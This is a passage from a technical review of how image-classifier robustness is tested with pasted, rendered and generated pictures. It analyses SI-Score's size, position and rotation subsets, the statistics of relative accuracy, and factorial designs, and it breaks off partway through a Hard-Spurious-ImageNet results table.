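In pasting, a program copies a cut-out object onto a background at a chosen size, position and angle, without blending the two. Djolonga and colleagues made their test set SI-Score this way. The same object and background can appear in every picture. Once the cut-outs exist, each further picture takes almost no work, so it is practical to produce every combination of the factors. The results often look wrong, with hard outlines, light from two directions or a chair that hangs in the air. A cut-out also shows only the side of the object that faced the photographer, so a program can rotate it within the image plane but cannot show its other sides.

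Rendering draws the picture from a three-dimensional model of the object. The program takes a number for each property, such as the camera's distance and height or the direction of the light, so a tester can change one property without changing the others. The tester can move the camera around a piano or move a lamp and still get consistent shadows.

The supply of good 3D models limits this method. PUG: ImageNet, a rendered test set, covers 151 ImageNet classes. The rendering tool in *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) covers 560, including over 80% of the classes for musical instruments, furniture and vehicles but only about 13% of those for mammals.

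### Generating images from text

A text-to-image diffusion model needs only a prompt, not a mask or a 3D model. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) paired each of 113 classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, and gave Stable Diffusion a prompt for each pair, such as "A backpack in the wheat field". CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled between 93.75% and 95.79% of these images correctly, depending on the factor, compared with 74.64% on ImageNet. Unusual backgrounds and materials alone evidently did little to reduce its accuracy.

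The team wanted a difficult test set, so they kept only images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all misclassified. After people checked the quality, 4,835 images remained. ResNet-101, which was not used in the filtering, scored 12.64% on them, 55 percentage points below its ImageNet accuracy.

This brings back the selection bias of ImageNet-A. Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs, and CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.09% on those, lower than its 21.9% on ImageNet-D. Filtering alone can therefore produce accuracy this low without any change of background, texture or material. From this comparison, they conclude only that failures on generated images carry over to new models much as failures on photographs do, and their figures support that.

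The filter also left many images for some combinations of class and background and none for others. The unfiltered pool would be the better test of a background's effect, because it was built from every combination.

Chat models' scores on ImageNet-D cannot be compared with those of classifiers, because the chat models chose between only two classes and the classifiers chose from a long list. The team asked LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about pictures, to choose between the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP found most likely. Random guessing would score 50% on this task, and LLaVA scored 49.65%.

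### Why a prompt controls less than a number

Adding "in heavy snow" to a text-to-image generator's prompt may also change the object's shape and position, even if the generator starts from the same random noise. The words do not fix how much snow appears. The generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves open based on what tended to occur together in its training pictures, so snow may come with grey light and a distant camera. A test built this way can therefore reintroduce the correlations it was meant to break. A rendering program, by contrast, can double the camera's distance without moving the object, the lamp or the backdrop.

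Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, gave the generator something closer to a numerical control. They trained a small set of extra weights, a "slider", for each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight of the shifts are styles, such as cartoon or tattoo, and six are conditions such as snow, fog or a sandstorm. The generator then runs with the weights

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

where θ stands for its original weights, θ_LoRA for the slider and s for the strength of the shift. The team used six strengths from 0 to 2.5. They left the slider off for the first quarter of the noise removal, when the generator settles the layout, so the object mostly keeps its shape and place as the snow thickens. The comparison is with a generated picture at strength 0, not with a photograph, so the general difference between generated and real images largely drops out.

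They tested more than 40 classifiers on 192,168 images and found that the ranking depends on both the shift and its strength. On paintings, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the models it was compared with at low strength, but more at high strength. The ranking by average accuracy over all shifts can also change with strength. ResNet-50 was more accurate than CLIP ViT-L/14 with no shift (91% vs. 87%) but less accurate at the highest strength (72% vs. 82%). A test at a single strength would have shown only one of these two orderings.

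The control is still loose, since a higher slider setting increased the shift, as measured by CLIP, in only 73% of steps. A strong slider setting can also make the object unrecognisable, so the team discarded images that two of four automatic checks flagged. People then looked at 300 of the remaining images and found three that no longer showed the right class. The checks rely on CLIP and DINOv2, another large image model, and the larger versions of both were among the models that lost the least accuracy. These versions may well be more robust, but the filtering may also have biased the results in their favour.

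Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always attribute a failure to the intended shift. For example, a classifier that labels a cartoon dog "comic book" counts as wrong, although "comic book" is itself an ImageNet class.

### The methods compared

| Method | What stays fixed | What still leaks in | Realism | Main cost | Class coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating photographs | Nothing | All correlations between factors | Real photographs | Human judgement of every image (62,000 in ImageNet-X) | All 1,000 ImageNet classes |
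| Editing photographs | The object or its background, nearly | Traces of removal and blending | High | A mask for every object, and a diffusion model | 373 in ImageNet-E, 919 in its larger version |
| Pasting cut-outs | Object and background | Outlines, mismatched light, impossible placement | Low | Masks, then almost nothing per image | Any class with good cut-outs |
| Rendering 3D models | Every setting of the scene | Artificial surfaces, untypical models | Medium to high | Finding and checking models | 560 in MAPS, few of them mammals |
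| Generating from text | The prompt and starting noise, and with sliders the rough layout | Whatever the generator associates with the words | High | About 2,350 hours of graphics-processor time for CNS-Bench | Any class the generator draws reliably; 100 in CNS-Bench |

### Matching the method to the question

A tester who doesn't yet know which factor to suspect should start with annotated photographs, because they cover every class and contain no artefacts. A high error ratio for a factor is a good reason to run a controlled test on it.

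Pasting is usually the best way to control size and position. The tester can put the same object at every size in every position, which ImageNet-E does not do, and can repeat the grid on several backgrounds. If the pasted objects' outlines might affect the results, the tester can edit a few hundred of the same objects into natural scenes and check whether accuracy still varies with size and position in the same way.

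A tester can study the effect of background either by pasting objects onto new backgrounds or by editing the backgrounds of photographs. The tester should compare one new background with another, because a comparison with the original photograph also includes the effect of the editing. Generating images from prompts gives far more varied scenes, provided that the tester keeps every image that shows the right class, including those that are easy to classify.

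To vary viewpoint, a benchmark should use rendered 3D models, because an object cut out of a photo can be shown from only one side. Where no good model exists, as for most dog breeds, researchers can instead photograph a few real objects from measured angles, though the test will be small. Lighting should also be varied by rendering, because a cut-out keeps the shadows from its original photo.

Style has no natural unit, so a generator with graded strengths is the most practical way to control it. The tester should have people check what each strength looks like. In CNS-Bench, people could clearly see the intended shift in only 24% of images at strength 1, compared with 84% at strength 2.5, so a classifier that does well at strength 1 may not have been tested on much of a shift.

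## Measuring size, position and rotation with pasted objects

In 2020, Djolonga and colleagues at Google Research released SI-Score (Synthetic Interventions on Scenes for Robustness Evaluation), a set of pictures with pasted objects. Yung, Romijnders and colleagues then used it in *SI-SCORE* (2021) to compare several kinds of network. The Google team also published the code, so a tester can build a similar set from other objects. The procedure is easy to copy, but some of its details distort the results unless the tester corrects for them.

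### Building the pictures

The objects come from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs with segmentation masks for many of the objects in them. The team used only classes that correspond to an ImageNet class, so ImageNet classifiers can be tested without further training. They dropped every object tagged as occluded or as cut off by the edge of the photograph, because a missing leg or handle would recur in hundreds of test pictures. They then removed by hand any objects that were highly incomplete or wrongly labelled. This left 614 objects in 62 classes, about ten per class.

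The team used 867 nature photographs from the website Pexels as backgrounds. They excluded photographs with a prominent object, such as an animal or person, because a classifier that correctly named that object would be marked wrong. Some of the resulting scenes are strange, such as the tilted taxi in front of a mountain view shown in *Tilt your Head* (2024), a later paper that used SI-Score.

The team sampled two backgrounds for each object, which gives 1,228 pairs, and produced each pair at every setting of the factor under study.

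There are three subsets, one for each factor. The full cross product in the table is the number of settings multiplied by 1,228.

| Subset | What varies | What stays fixed | Settings | Full cross product | Published pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Object covers 1% to 100% of the picture's area, in steps of 1% | Upright, in the centre | 100 | 122,800 | 92,884 |
| Position | Centre of the object lies on a 21-by-21 grid | Upright, 20% of the area | 441 | 541,548 | 479,184 |
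| Rotation | 18 angles from 1 to 341 degrees, in steps of 20, each at four sizes (20%, 50%, 80% and 100%) | In the centre | 72 | 88,416 | 39,540 |

The three published subsets add up to 611,608 pictures. Each is smaller than the full cross product, and the rotation subset has less than half the pictures it should have.

### Why pictures are missing

In the size and rotation subsets, the team kept a picture only if at least 95% of the object lay inside the frame. Large objects often fail this rule. A solid bar four times as long as it is wide reaches from one side of a square picture to the other when it covers 25% of the area. At 28%, more than 5% of the bar lies outside the frame, so it appears at only 27 of the 100 sizes. A square object that covers 80% of the picture fits when upright, but about 9% of it falls outside when it is turned by 45 degrees, so the rule keeps it at some angles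 and removes it at others.

The filter explains the missing pictures in these two subsets, but it also breaks the design, because the mix of objects now changes along with the factor. At the largest sizes only compact objects remain. If compact objects are easy to recognise, accuracy will rise with size even if size itself has no effect.

In the rotation subset, the filter ties the angle to the size of the object. If every picture at 20% of the area passed, only about 26% of the pictures at the three larger sizes did, and the rejected pictures are mainly those at diagonal angles. Suppose a classifier recognises 70% of large objects and 50% of small ones at every angle. If half of the nearly upright pictures show large objects but only a fifth of the diagonal ones do, its average accuracy will be 60% near upright and 54% on the diagonal. Rotation would seem to lower accuracy by six points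 although it has no effect. To avoid this, a tester should analyse each size separately and use only the object-background pairs that survive at every angle being compared. The same restriction corrects the size curve, but it requires either dropping the long, thin objects or ending the curve at a smaller size.

The published count for the position subset is harder to explain. Yung and colleagues say they left this subset unfiltered, because the 95% rule would have removed almost every picture with an object near the edge, yet the count is 62,364 short of the full cross product. A copy of SI-Score hosted by TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, has 541,548 pictures in this subset, or 1,228 at every position. The copy's counts for size and rotation agree with the papers.

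The papers' total may be lower because it comes from a version in which at least half of each object had to be visible. That rule would keep a square object at 89% of the positions and an object twice as long as it is wide at 87%, and the published count is 88.5% of the full count. The team did apply a 50% rule as a check, but this explanation is only a guess from the arithmetic. A tester should count the pictures at each position in whichever copy they use.

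### What else changes with position and size

The grid of positions extends to the border of the picture, so an object can be centred on an edge, with half of it outside, or on a corner, with three quarters outside. The next table shows how many of the 441 positions would qualify under different rules, assuming a square picture and a square object at the subset's fixed size of 20%.

| Share of the object that must be visible | Positions that qualify |
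|---|---|
| 95% | 121 |
| 75% | 221 |
| 50% | 393 |
| 25% (no filter) | 441 |

Part of the object is missing at nearly three quarters of the positions, so a fall in accuracy towards the edge reflects both the object's distance from the centre and its missing parts.

The team says that at least 25% of each object stays in view, but this is strictly true only of the rectangle around the object. For example, a guitar that leans to the right has little in the lower right quarter of its rectangle. If its centre lies on the top left corner of the picture, only that quarter is in view.

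To check whether missing parts explained their results, Djolonga and colleagues repeated the position analysis using only pictures in which at least 50% of the object was visible, and again with a limit of 75%. The results were similar. They acknowledge that the effect is harder to see with the 75% limit, because it removes most positions near the edges. The check makes it unlikely that badly cut objects alone explain why networks trained on more data were less sensitive to position. However, the check does not show how much of the accuracy lost at the border is due to position.

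A tester can find that out with one more set of pictures. For each picture near the edge, the program cuts off the same part of the object and pastes the rest at the centre. The difference between the whole and the cut object at the centre measures the effect of the missing part. The difference between the cut object at the centre and the same cut object at the edge measures the effect of position. (The straight cut would look artificial in the middle of a picture, so this control is imperfect too.)

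The standard central crop used to prepare pictures for the network can make the problem worse, because it removes a strip along every side. A square object centred on a corner of a SI-Score picture would have about 13% of its area visible after the crop, down from 25%. The tester should shrink the whole picture to the network's input size without cropping it.

Enlarging a pasted object from 5% to 60% of the image also shrinks the visible background from 95% to 40%. The two areas always add up to the whole image, so no amount of extra data can separate the effect of a larger object from the effect of less background. The tester can at least learn how much the background matters by repeating the size test on different kinds of background.

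Resizing also changes sharpness. A cut-out 80 pixels wide looks blurred when enlarged to 200 pixels, so a network may fail on it because of the blur rather than the size. Using only cut-outs at least as large as the largest size in the test prevents this blur. Shrinking them still removes fine detail, but small objects in real photographs also show less detail than large ones.

### Relative accuracy

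The basic result of a SI-Score test is the classifier's top-1 accuracy at each value of the factor being tested, averaged over all objects and backgrounds. Size gives a curve with 100 points, rotation gives an 18-point curve for each object size, and position gives a map with 441 points. The copy in TensorFlow's library has fields for each example's image, identifier and two labels, but none for size, position or angle, so anyone using this copy needs another source for those values.

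Both papers then divide each accuracy by a reference value for the same network. Let A(v) be the accuracy at factor value v. The relative accuracy is

R(v) = A(v) / A_ref

Yung and colleagues use the highest accuracy at any value as A_ref. Djolonga and colleagues do the same for size and rotation, but for position they use the 95th percentile of accuracy, which only about 22 of the 441 positions exceed. Those positions therefore have a relative accuracy above 1, and the values in the two papers' position maps are on slightly different scales.

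Dividing by a reference lets us compare the shapes of two curves even when one network is better overall. But it hides which network is better, as in this invented example.

| | Accuracy at the centre | Accuracy in the corner | Relative accuracy in the corner | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 20 |
| Model B | 50% | 45% | 0.90 | 5 |

Model B is less accurate than model A at both positions, but its relative accuracy makes it look more robust. Measuring the drop in percentage points instead of the ratio gives the same misleading order. Random guessing would look even more robust, with a relative accuracy of about 1 at every position. Model A is the better choice for a camera whose images have objects in the corners.

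Relative accuracy can also favour the stronger model. Suppose that training on more data triples model A's odds of a correct answer at both positions. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 92% at the centre and from 60% to 82% in the corner, so its relative accuracy in the corner rises from 0.75 to 0.89. The curve is flatter, even though the model's odds improved by the same factor at both positions and it learned nothing specific to corners.

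A tester can avoid both problems by publishing raw accuracies alongside the relative ones and by comparing networks that are about equally accurate. Yung and colleagues matched most of their pairs on ImageNet accuracy because it correlates strongly with absolute robustness. Two networks with equal ImageNet accuracy may still differ in accuracy on SI-Score's 62 classes and odd scenes, so it would be better to check that they also agree at an easy setting of the test itself, such as a large, upright object in the centre.

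### How precise the curves are

If the pictures at one position were independent of each other, the standard error of the accuracy p measured on n of them would be

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The papers' count gives about 1,087 pictures per position. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points and the 95% margin is about three points either way. With the 1,228 pictures per position in TensorFlow's copy, the standard error is 1.4 points. Neighbouring positions on a map can easily differ by two or three points by chance.

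The real standard error is larger because the pictures are not independent. Each object appears on two backgrounds, and a classifier that recognises a teapot on one will usually recognise it on the other. If the two answers always agreed, the 1,087 pictures would carry only as much information as about 543 independent ones, and the standard error would be 2.1 points.

Repetition matters even more for averages over the whole map. Treating all 479,184 pictures as independent would put the standard error of the overall accuracy at 0.07 points, which is far too low because the pictures show the same 614 objects repeatedly. In the extreme case where a classifier either always recognises an object or never does, the standard error is about two points, the same as for 614 separate pictures.

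The bootstrap is a simple way to get a sound estimate of the error. The tester draws 614 objects at random from the 614 in the set, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time an object is drawn, the tester includes all its pictures. The tester then computes the whole curve for this sample and repeats the process at least a thousand times. The spread of the results at each factor value gives the error there. To support a claim about classes beyond the 62, the tester should draw classes instead of objects. The error will usually be larger, because there are fewer classes than objects and objects of the same class tend to be easy or hard together.

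The repetition that makes a single accuracy less certain makes a difference between two accuracies more certain. Suppose that a classifier gets 500 of 1,000 object-background pairs right at the centre and 460 right at some position near the edge. If the two groups of pictures had nothing in common, the standard error of the four-point difference would be about 2.2 points, and chance could easily explain it. But the groups contain the same pairs, so the tester can count the pairs on which the classifier's answers disagree. Say that 70 pairs are right only at the centre and 30 only near the edge. The standard error of the difference is then

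√(70 + 30 − (70 − 30)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.010

or one point, and the difference is four times as large. An object that is hard everywhere adds nothing to the disagreement and so drops out. (This formula still treats the two backgrounds of an object as independent, which the bootstrap does not.) The same method works for two networks tested on the same pictures, and a comparison of two curves should always use it.

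Dividing by the maximum introduces a further error. If a classifier's true accuracy were 50% at all 441 positions, with independent errors of 1.5 points, the highest measured accuracy would be about 54.5%. The average relative accuracy would then be about 0.92, even though position has no effect on the classifier. Dividing by the 95th percentile would give about 0.95. The bias in SI-Score should be smaller, because an easy object is easy at most positions and raises the accuracy at all of them together. A tester can remove the bias by fixing the reference in advance, for example as the average accuracy over the nine central positions.

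### More data and larger networks

Djolonga and colleagues used the set to test whether networks become less sensitive to size, position and rotation when they are larger or have more training data. They reused the networks from their experiment with larger training sets, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide. Each was trained on between 1.3 million and 13 million ImageNet pictures and then further on the usual 1,000 classes. The table gives relative accuracy, as a percentage of each network's own best value. The angles are for one direction of rotation.

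| Setting | ResNet-50, 1.3 million | ResNet-50, 13 million | ResNet-101x3, 1.3 million | ResNet-101x3, 13 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object covers 10% of the picture | 39.7 | 53.8 | 47.3 | 59.5 |
| 20% | 58.7 | 71.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| 50% | 79.1 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Turned by about 20 degrees | 83.3 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 91.5 |
| 60 degrees | 61.5 | 65.4 | 60.3 | 71.2 |
| 120 degrees | 51.5 | 53.0 | 46.9 | 60.1 |
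| 180 degrees | 64.7 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 70.0 |

The team concluded that more data made the networks less sensitive to object size, position and rotation, especially the larger network. On the position maps, relative accuracy improved more in the outer regions than near the centre, again more clearly for the larger network.

The figures for small objects support the first part of this conclusion well. For rotation, ten times as much data changed the ResNet-50's relative accuracy by less than five points at any angle, and sometimes lowered it slightly, while the ResNet-101x3 gained between six and 13 points at every angle away from upright. A larger network alone was not enough either, since with 1.3 million pictures the ResNet-101x3 was no less sensitive to rotation than the ResNet-50.

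For size, the claim that larger networks benefit more from extra data does not hold in this table. At 10% of the area, the extra data improved the ResNet-50 by 14 points and the larger network by 12. At 50%, the larger network's relative accuracy fell slightly. The team repeated the experiment on JFT, a private Google image collection, and there the larger network did gain more at 10% of the area, by 17 points compared with 13.5.

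Networks trained on more data tend to be more accurate overall, which can flatten a curve without any specific improvement on small or tilted objects. The ResNet-50 results provide some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. A general improvement should flatten both of the network's curves, but its relative accuracy rose by 14 points for small objects and by only 1.5 points at 120 degrees. More data seem to have helped it with small objects in particular. This argument is indirect, and the raw accuracies would be stronger evidence.

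The 95% filter also affects the size rows of the table. All four networks did best at 100% of the area, where the filter leaves the fewest objects, so every figure in those rows is relative to accuracy on an unusual group of objects that nearly fill the frame.

The filter may also partly explain the rise at 180 degrees. An upside-down object fits the frame about as well as an upright one, so the subset should have more large, easily recognised objects at 180 degrees than at 120 or 140. Alternatively, upside-down objects may be easier for networks to classify than slanted ones because upside-down objects keep their vertical and horizontal edges. Comparing the angles at the smallest of the four sizes, where nearly all objects should fit, would help distinguish these explanations.

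### Two kinds of normalisation

Yung and colleagues first compared two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one with batch normalisation and one with group normalisation. Both methods rescale the values inside a network to keep them in a workable range. Batch normalisation does this with averages over many training pictures, which stay fixed at test time, while group normalisation computes new averages for each picture.

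The network with group normalisation was more accurate on small objects, and the one with batch normalisation was more accurate on objects that cover at least 40% of the picture. An average score over all sizes would have hidden this reversal. The better choice of network depends on the size of the objects it will have to classify in use. Yung and colleagues point out that objects usually cover less than 40% of a picture, as in the view from a self-driving car, which favours group normalisation.

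The network with batch normalisation was also more sensitive to position and seemed slightly more sensitive to rotation. These differences are in relative accuracy, so they do not simply reflect one network being better overall. But the position test uses objects at 20% of the area, a size at which group normalisation does better anyway, and the result might differ for large objects.

The team did not explain the difference. One possibility is that a small object on a plain background produces internal values far from the fixed training averages, which would hurt only the network with batch normalisation. Comparing two networks also doesn't show what the choice of normalisation does in general, because networks of the same design can differ after training from different random starting points. A tester would need several of each kind to attribute the crossing to normalisation. Yung and colleagues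 wanted to see whether the crossing persists with larger networks and more data.

### Vision transformers near the edge

The team next compared vision transformers with BiT networks, which are ResNets with group normalisation, in pairs matched on ImageNet accuracy. ViT-B/16 and BiT-R101x3 were trained on ImageNet, while ViT-L/32 and BiT-R50x1 were first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

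The transformers had much higher relative accuracy when the object was close to the edge. Between the centre and the edge, they were slightly ahead in most positions.

Yung and colleagues suggest zero padding as a possible cause. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, and near the border, the filters extend past the edge. BiT networks fill the missing area with zeros, so an object near the border produces different internal values from the same object in the middle. A vision transformer needs no such padding because it cuts the picture into square patches that fit exactly.

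The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it. Objects at the edge are also partly outside the frame, so the transformers may do better there because they are better at recognising an object from a part of it, regardless of padding. Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by pasting the same cut-off objects at the centre. If the transformers still lead there, their advantage comes from recognising incomplete objects. Testers could also train two convolutional networks that differ only in their type of padding and compare their position maps.

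A transformer might do better when an object sits squarely within its patches than when patch boundaries cut across the object, and its position map would then show a regular grid pattern. SI-Score's 21-by-21 grid is too coarse to reveal this pattern, because its points are about 11 pixels apart on an image 224 pixels wide, while the patches of a ViT-B/16 are only 16 pixels wide. The team therefore made a 56-by-56 grid with points four pixels apart, so that each ViT-B/16 patch contains 4 × 4 positions and each ViT-L/32 patch contains 8 × 8.

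They inspected the maps by eye and saw no grid pattern, either in the accuracies or in the differences between networks. A more sensitive check would average the accuracy over all positions that share the same place within a patch and compare the averages (16 for a ViT-B/16). The objects were also large compared with the patches. A square object at 20% of the area is about 100 pixels wide and covers some six patches in each direction, so moving it by a few pixels changes little more than its outline. The result doesn't rule out a pattern for objects about as small as a patch.

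The comparisons for size and rotation used partly different pairs of networks and showed only small differences. Among networks trained on ImageNet alone, a BiT-R101x1 was slightly better than a ViT-B/16 on small objects and perhaps slightly less sensitive to rotation. Among those trained on ImageNet-21K, a BiT-R50x3 and a ViT-B/16 were about equally sensitive to size, and the transformer seemed slightly less sensitive to rotation. Because the ranking for rotation changed with the training data, these results give no reason to prefer either design for tilted objects.

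### CLIP and a standard ResNet-50

The team's last comparison used CLIP without any training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP picks the class whose written name best fits the picture. The CLIP models they tested were more than ten percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than a standard ResNet-50.

The version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 was slightly less sensitive to position than the standard ResNet-50 with group normalisation. Both CLIP models were less sensitive to rotation, the ResNet-based one more clearly than the transformer. The results for size were mixed. CLIP may have been slightly ahead on small objects, and the standard network on medium-sized ones.

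Yung and colleagues found the position result somewhat surprising, since more accurate networks tend to be more robust, but noted that it agrees with CLIP's good scores on other robustness tests. It is also their least reliable comparison, because they could not find a standard network with ImageNet accuracy as low as CLIP's and used a more accurate one. Relative accuracy can make the weaker model in such a pair look more robust. A network between the two in accuracy, or the standard ResNet-50 stopped early in its training, would have made the comparison fairer. Both CLIP models date from 2021, and neither result should be assumed to hold for the much larger models trained on web data since then.

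### What separate subsets can reveal

*Tilt your Head*, a later paper, uses the three subsets to test ITS, a method meant to help an existing classifier cope better with tilted, shifted or resized pictures. With a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, ITS clearly improved accuracy on the rotation subset, left it unchanged on the size subset and slightly lowered it on the position subset. A single average over all of SI-Score's pictures might have hidden the rotation gain entirely, because 78% of the pictures are in the position subset.

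The paper hypothesizes that ImageNet pictures already vary a lot in object size and position, so a classifier trained on them has less to gain on those factors. This is consistent with the random crops used in training, which enlarge and shift objects. It is less consistent with Djolonga and colleagues' results, in which a ResNet-50 trained on 1.3 million pictures kept only 40% of its best accuracy when objects covered 10% of the image. That network, at least, had room to improve on size, and ITS may have been a poor way to achieve it.

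All the position results in this work come from upright objects at a single size. A network that classifies off-centre objects well when they cover 20% of the picture might do much worse when they cover 5%, and neither the position subset nor the size subset contains a picture that would show this.

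## Varying several factors together

Several test sets published since SI-Score change two or more factors in the same picture, such as an object's size and position.

### What single-factor tests miss

A one-factor-at-a-time design starts from a baseline, such as a large object in the centre, and changes one factor while holding the others fixed. SI-Score's size and position results come from this design. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of large, centred objects, 80% of small, centred ones and 85% of large ones in a corner. If the losses of 10 and 5 percentage points add together, it will correctly label 75% of small objects in a corner, but it could also label only 40% correctly with the same three measured accuracies.

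*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) measured the effects of combined changes on vision-based driving. Moving from rural to urban scenes lowered performance by 31.15% on average, and moving from day to night lowered it by 31.00%. Making both changes together lowered it by only 28.63%, though the separate losses add up to about 62%. The paper suggests that city lights at night may restore edges that the networks rely on. Other pairs lowered performance far more, such as changing spring to summer along with day to night, which lowered it by 81.02%.

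*M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, found some failures only under joint changes. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly in their original form and under every single-factor change, about a fifth failed at least two joint tests. This share depends heavily on the number of tests, and each question went through about 40 single-factor tests and 400 joint ones. If every joint test had a 0.2% chance of failure, 19% of the questions would fail at least two. The experiment is good evidence that single-factor tests miss some failures, but joint changes may still cause these failures only rarely.

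### Interaction depends on the scale

Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Let p₀₀ be the accuracy at the baseline, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the accuracies with only the first or only the second factor changed, and p₁₁ the accuracy with both changed. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, which deals with trials of two treatments at once, gives three measures of interaction that work equally well for accuracy:

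difference: p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

ratio: (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁)

odds ratio: the same as the ratio, with each p replaced by its odds, p / (1 − p)

Without an interaction, the difference is 0, and the ratio and odds ratio are both 1. When the classifier above gets 75% of the small corner objects right, its four accuracies give a difference of 0, a ratio of 0.99 and an odds ratio of 1.19, so they show no interaction in percentage points but a modest one in odds.

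Two factors can interact on one scale but not on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. A claim that two factors interact therefore means little unless the tester names the scale. Percentage points are useful for counting mistakes, since a loss of five points means five more errors per 100 pictures. But accuracy cannot fall below zero, so a classifier already at 8% can lose only eight more points, and any further change to the pictures will seem almost harmless. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, notes that stretching such a bounded scale can make some interactions disappear.

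Stretching the scale cannot remove an interaction, however, if a change raises accuracy in one setting and lowers it in another, because the values stay in the same order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes this point about genes whose effect changes direction with the environment. The driving results also contain such a reversal, since moving to the city lowered performance by day but slightly raised it at night (if the 2.4-point gap is larger than the sampling error).

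Two changes can do more damage together than either does alone, even if they don't interact. In *SeFaR* (2026), changing the lighting made a network fail 29.1% of tests, changing the traffic-light poles made it fail 26.7%, and changing both made it fail 51.3%. *SeFaR* takes this as a sign that combined changes amplify the network's weakness. But if the two changes caused failures independently, the expected rate would be 1 − 0.709 × 0.733, or 48%, and adding the two rates gives 55.8%. The measured rate lies between these figures, so two separate weaknesses could account for nearly all of it.

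### Three designs

A full cross product can reveal any interaction among the chosen values. *PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023), a family of rendered test sets from Meta, includes PUG: Animals, which shows every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four surface textures and four camera angles, for a total of 215,040 pictures.

The cross product also measures each factor's average effect more precisely with the same number of pictures. With 1,200 pictures and two factors of two values each, a one-factor-at-a-time design has three settings of 400 pictures and measures each effect by comparing 400 pictures with 400. The cross product has four settings of 300, but it uses every picture to measure both effects, so each comparison is between 600 pictures and 600. If the pictures are independent and accuracy is near 50%, the standard error falls from 3.5 percentage points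 to 2.9. The interaction has a larger standard error, 5.8 points, so measuring it as precisely as the average effects would take four times as many pictures.

The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable, as it did for photographs. Latin hypercube sampling lets the tester choose the number of pictures. To make n pictures, the program divides each factor's range into n equal slices and shuffles each factor's slices separately. The first picture uses the first slice on every shuffled list, the second picture uses the second, and so on. The program picks a random value within each slice.

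With five pictures, for example, the shuffled slices might be 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 for object size and 2, 5, 4, 1, 3 for distance from the centre. The first picture then has a medium-sized object fairly near the centre, and the second has a very small object far from the centre. The five pictures cover only five of the 25 combinations, but every slice of size and of distance appears exactly once. Ordinary random sampling might have left several slices out.

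| Design | Pictures per object for nine factors with ten values each | Interactions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 82 | None | Every result holds only at the baseline |
| Full cross product | 1,000,000,000 | All, among the chosen values | Cost |
| Latin hypercube | As many as the tester chooses | Usually pairs of factors | Needs a fitted formula to separate the effects |

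A Latin hypercube covers each factor's range evenly, but not the combinations of factors. Suppose a tester makes 5,000 pictures that vary nine factors. If each factor's range is cut in half, there are 512 combinations, with about ten pictures in each. If each range is cut into thirds, there are 19,683 combinations, and more than three quarters of them will have no picture. Any two factors are still well covered, with about 50 pictures in each square of a ten-by-ten grid. A sensible plan is to use a Latin hypercube to find the two or three factors that matter most, and then build a full cross product of those.

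### Size and position in ImageNet

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, built a small cross product of size, position and background. They first measured how strongly photographers' habits show in ImageNet, using the boxes that annotators had drawn around objects. For each class, they averaged two quantities over the objects in its pictures:

centre score = average of 1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|)

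size score = average of (h × w) / (H × W)

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the object's box to the centre of the picture, presumably as fractions of the picture's width and height. The box measures h by w and the picture H by W. A centred object has a centre score of 1, and an object whose box fills the picture has a size score of 1.

Most classes are highly centred, and the average object's box covers about half of the picture. "Toyshop" has the highest centre and size scores, "volleyball" the lowest centre score and "balance beam" the lowest size score. This is direct evidence of centre bias, but the two scores are linked, and large objects are centred partly because they can't be far from the middle without leaving the frame. For example, a square box that covers half of a square picture can be at most 15% of the picture's width away from the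 middle, so its centre score has to be at least 0.85.

The team then erased the objects and filled the holes with generated background. They ran ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, on these pictures and recorded how often it still predicted the missing object's class. It did so more often for classes with small, off-centre objects. They describe the correlation as rather weak, and erasing a smaller object also leaves more of the scene intact.

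### Hard-Spurious-ImageNet

The Hard-Spurious-ImageNet test set combines three object sizes with two positions and two kinds of background. A program cuts out the contents of an object's bounding box, resizes them to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide, and pastes the square into the centre or top right corner of a picture 224 pixels wide. The square covers about 6%, 14% or 25% of the picture. The background is either the object's own, with the object erased, or one taken from another class (called "random"). Each of the 12 combinations has 50 pictures per class.

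The table shows top-1 accuracy for two ResNet-50s. The baseline network was trained without data augmentation, the deliberate altering of training pictures. The augmented network was trained with a newer recipe that changes the colours and shapes of pictures, erases parts of them and mixes pictures together. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the baseline scores 76.13% and the augmented network 80.33%.

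| Network and object size | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 56 pixels | 38.62 | 32.53 | 8.71 | 7.03 |
| Baseline, 84 pixels | 56.46 | 52.47 | 28.44 | 27.37 |
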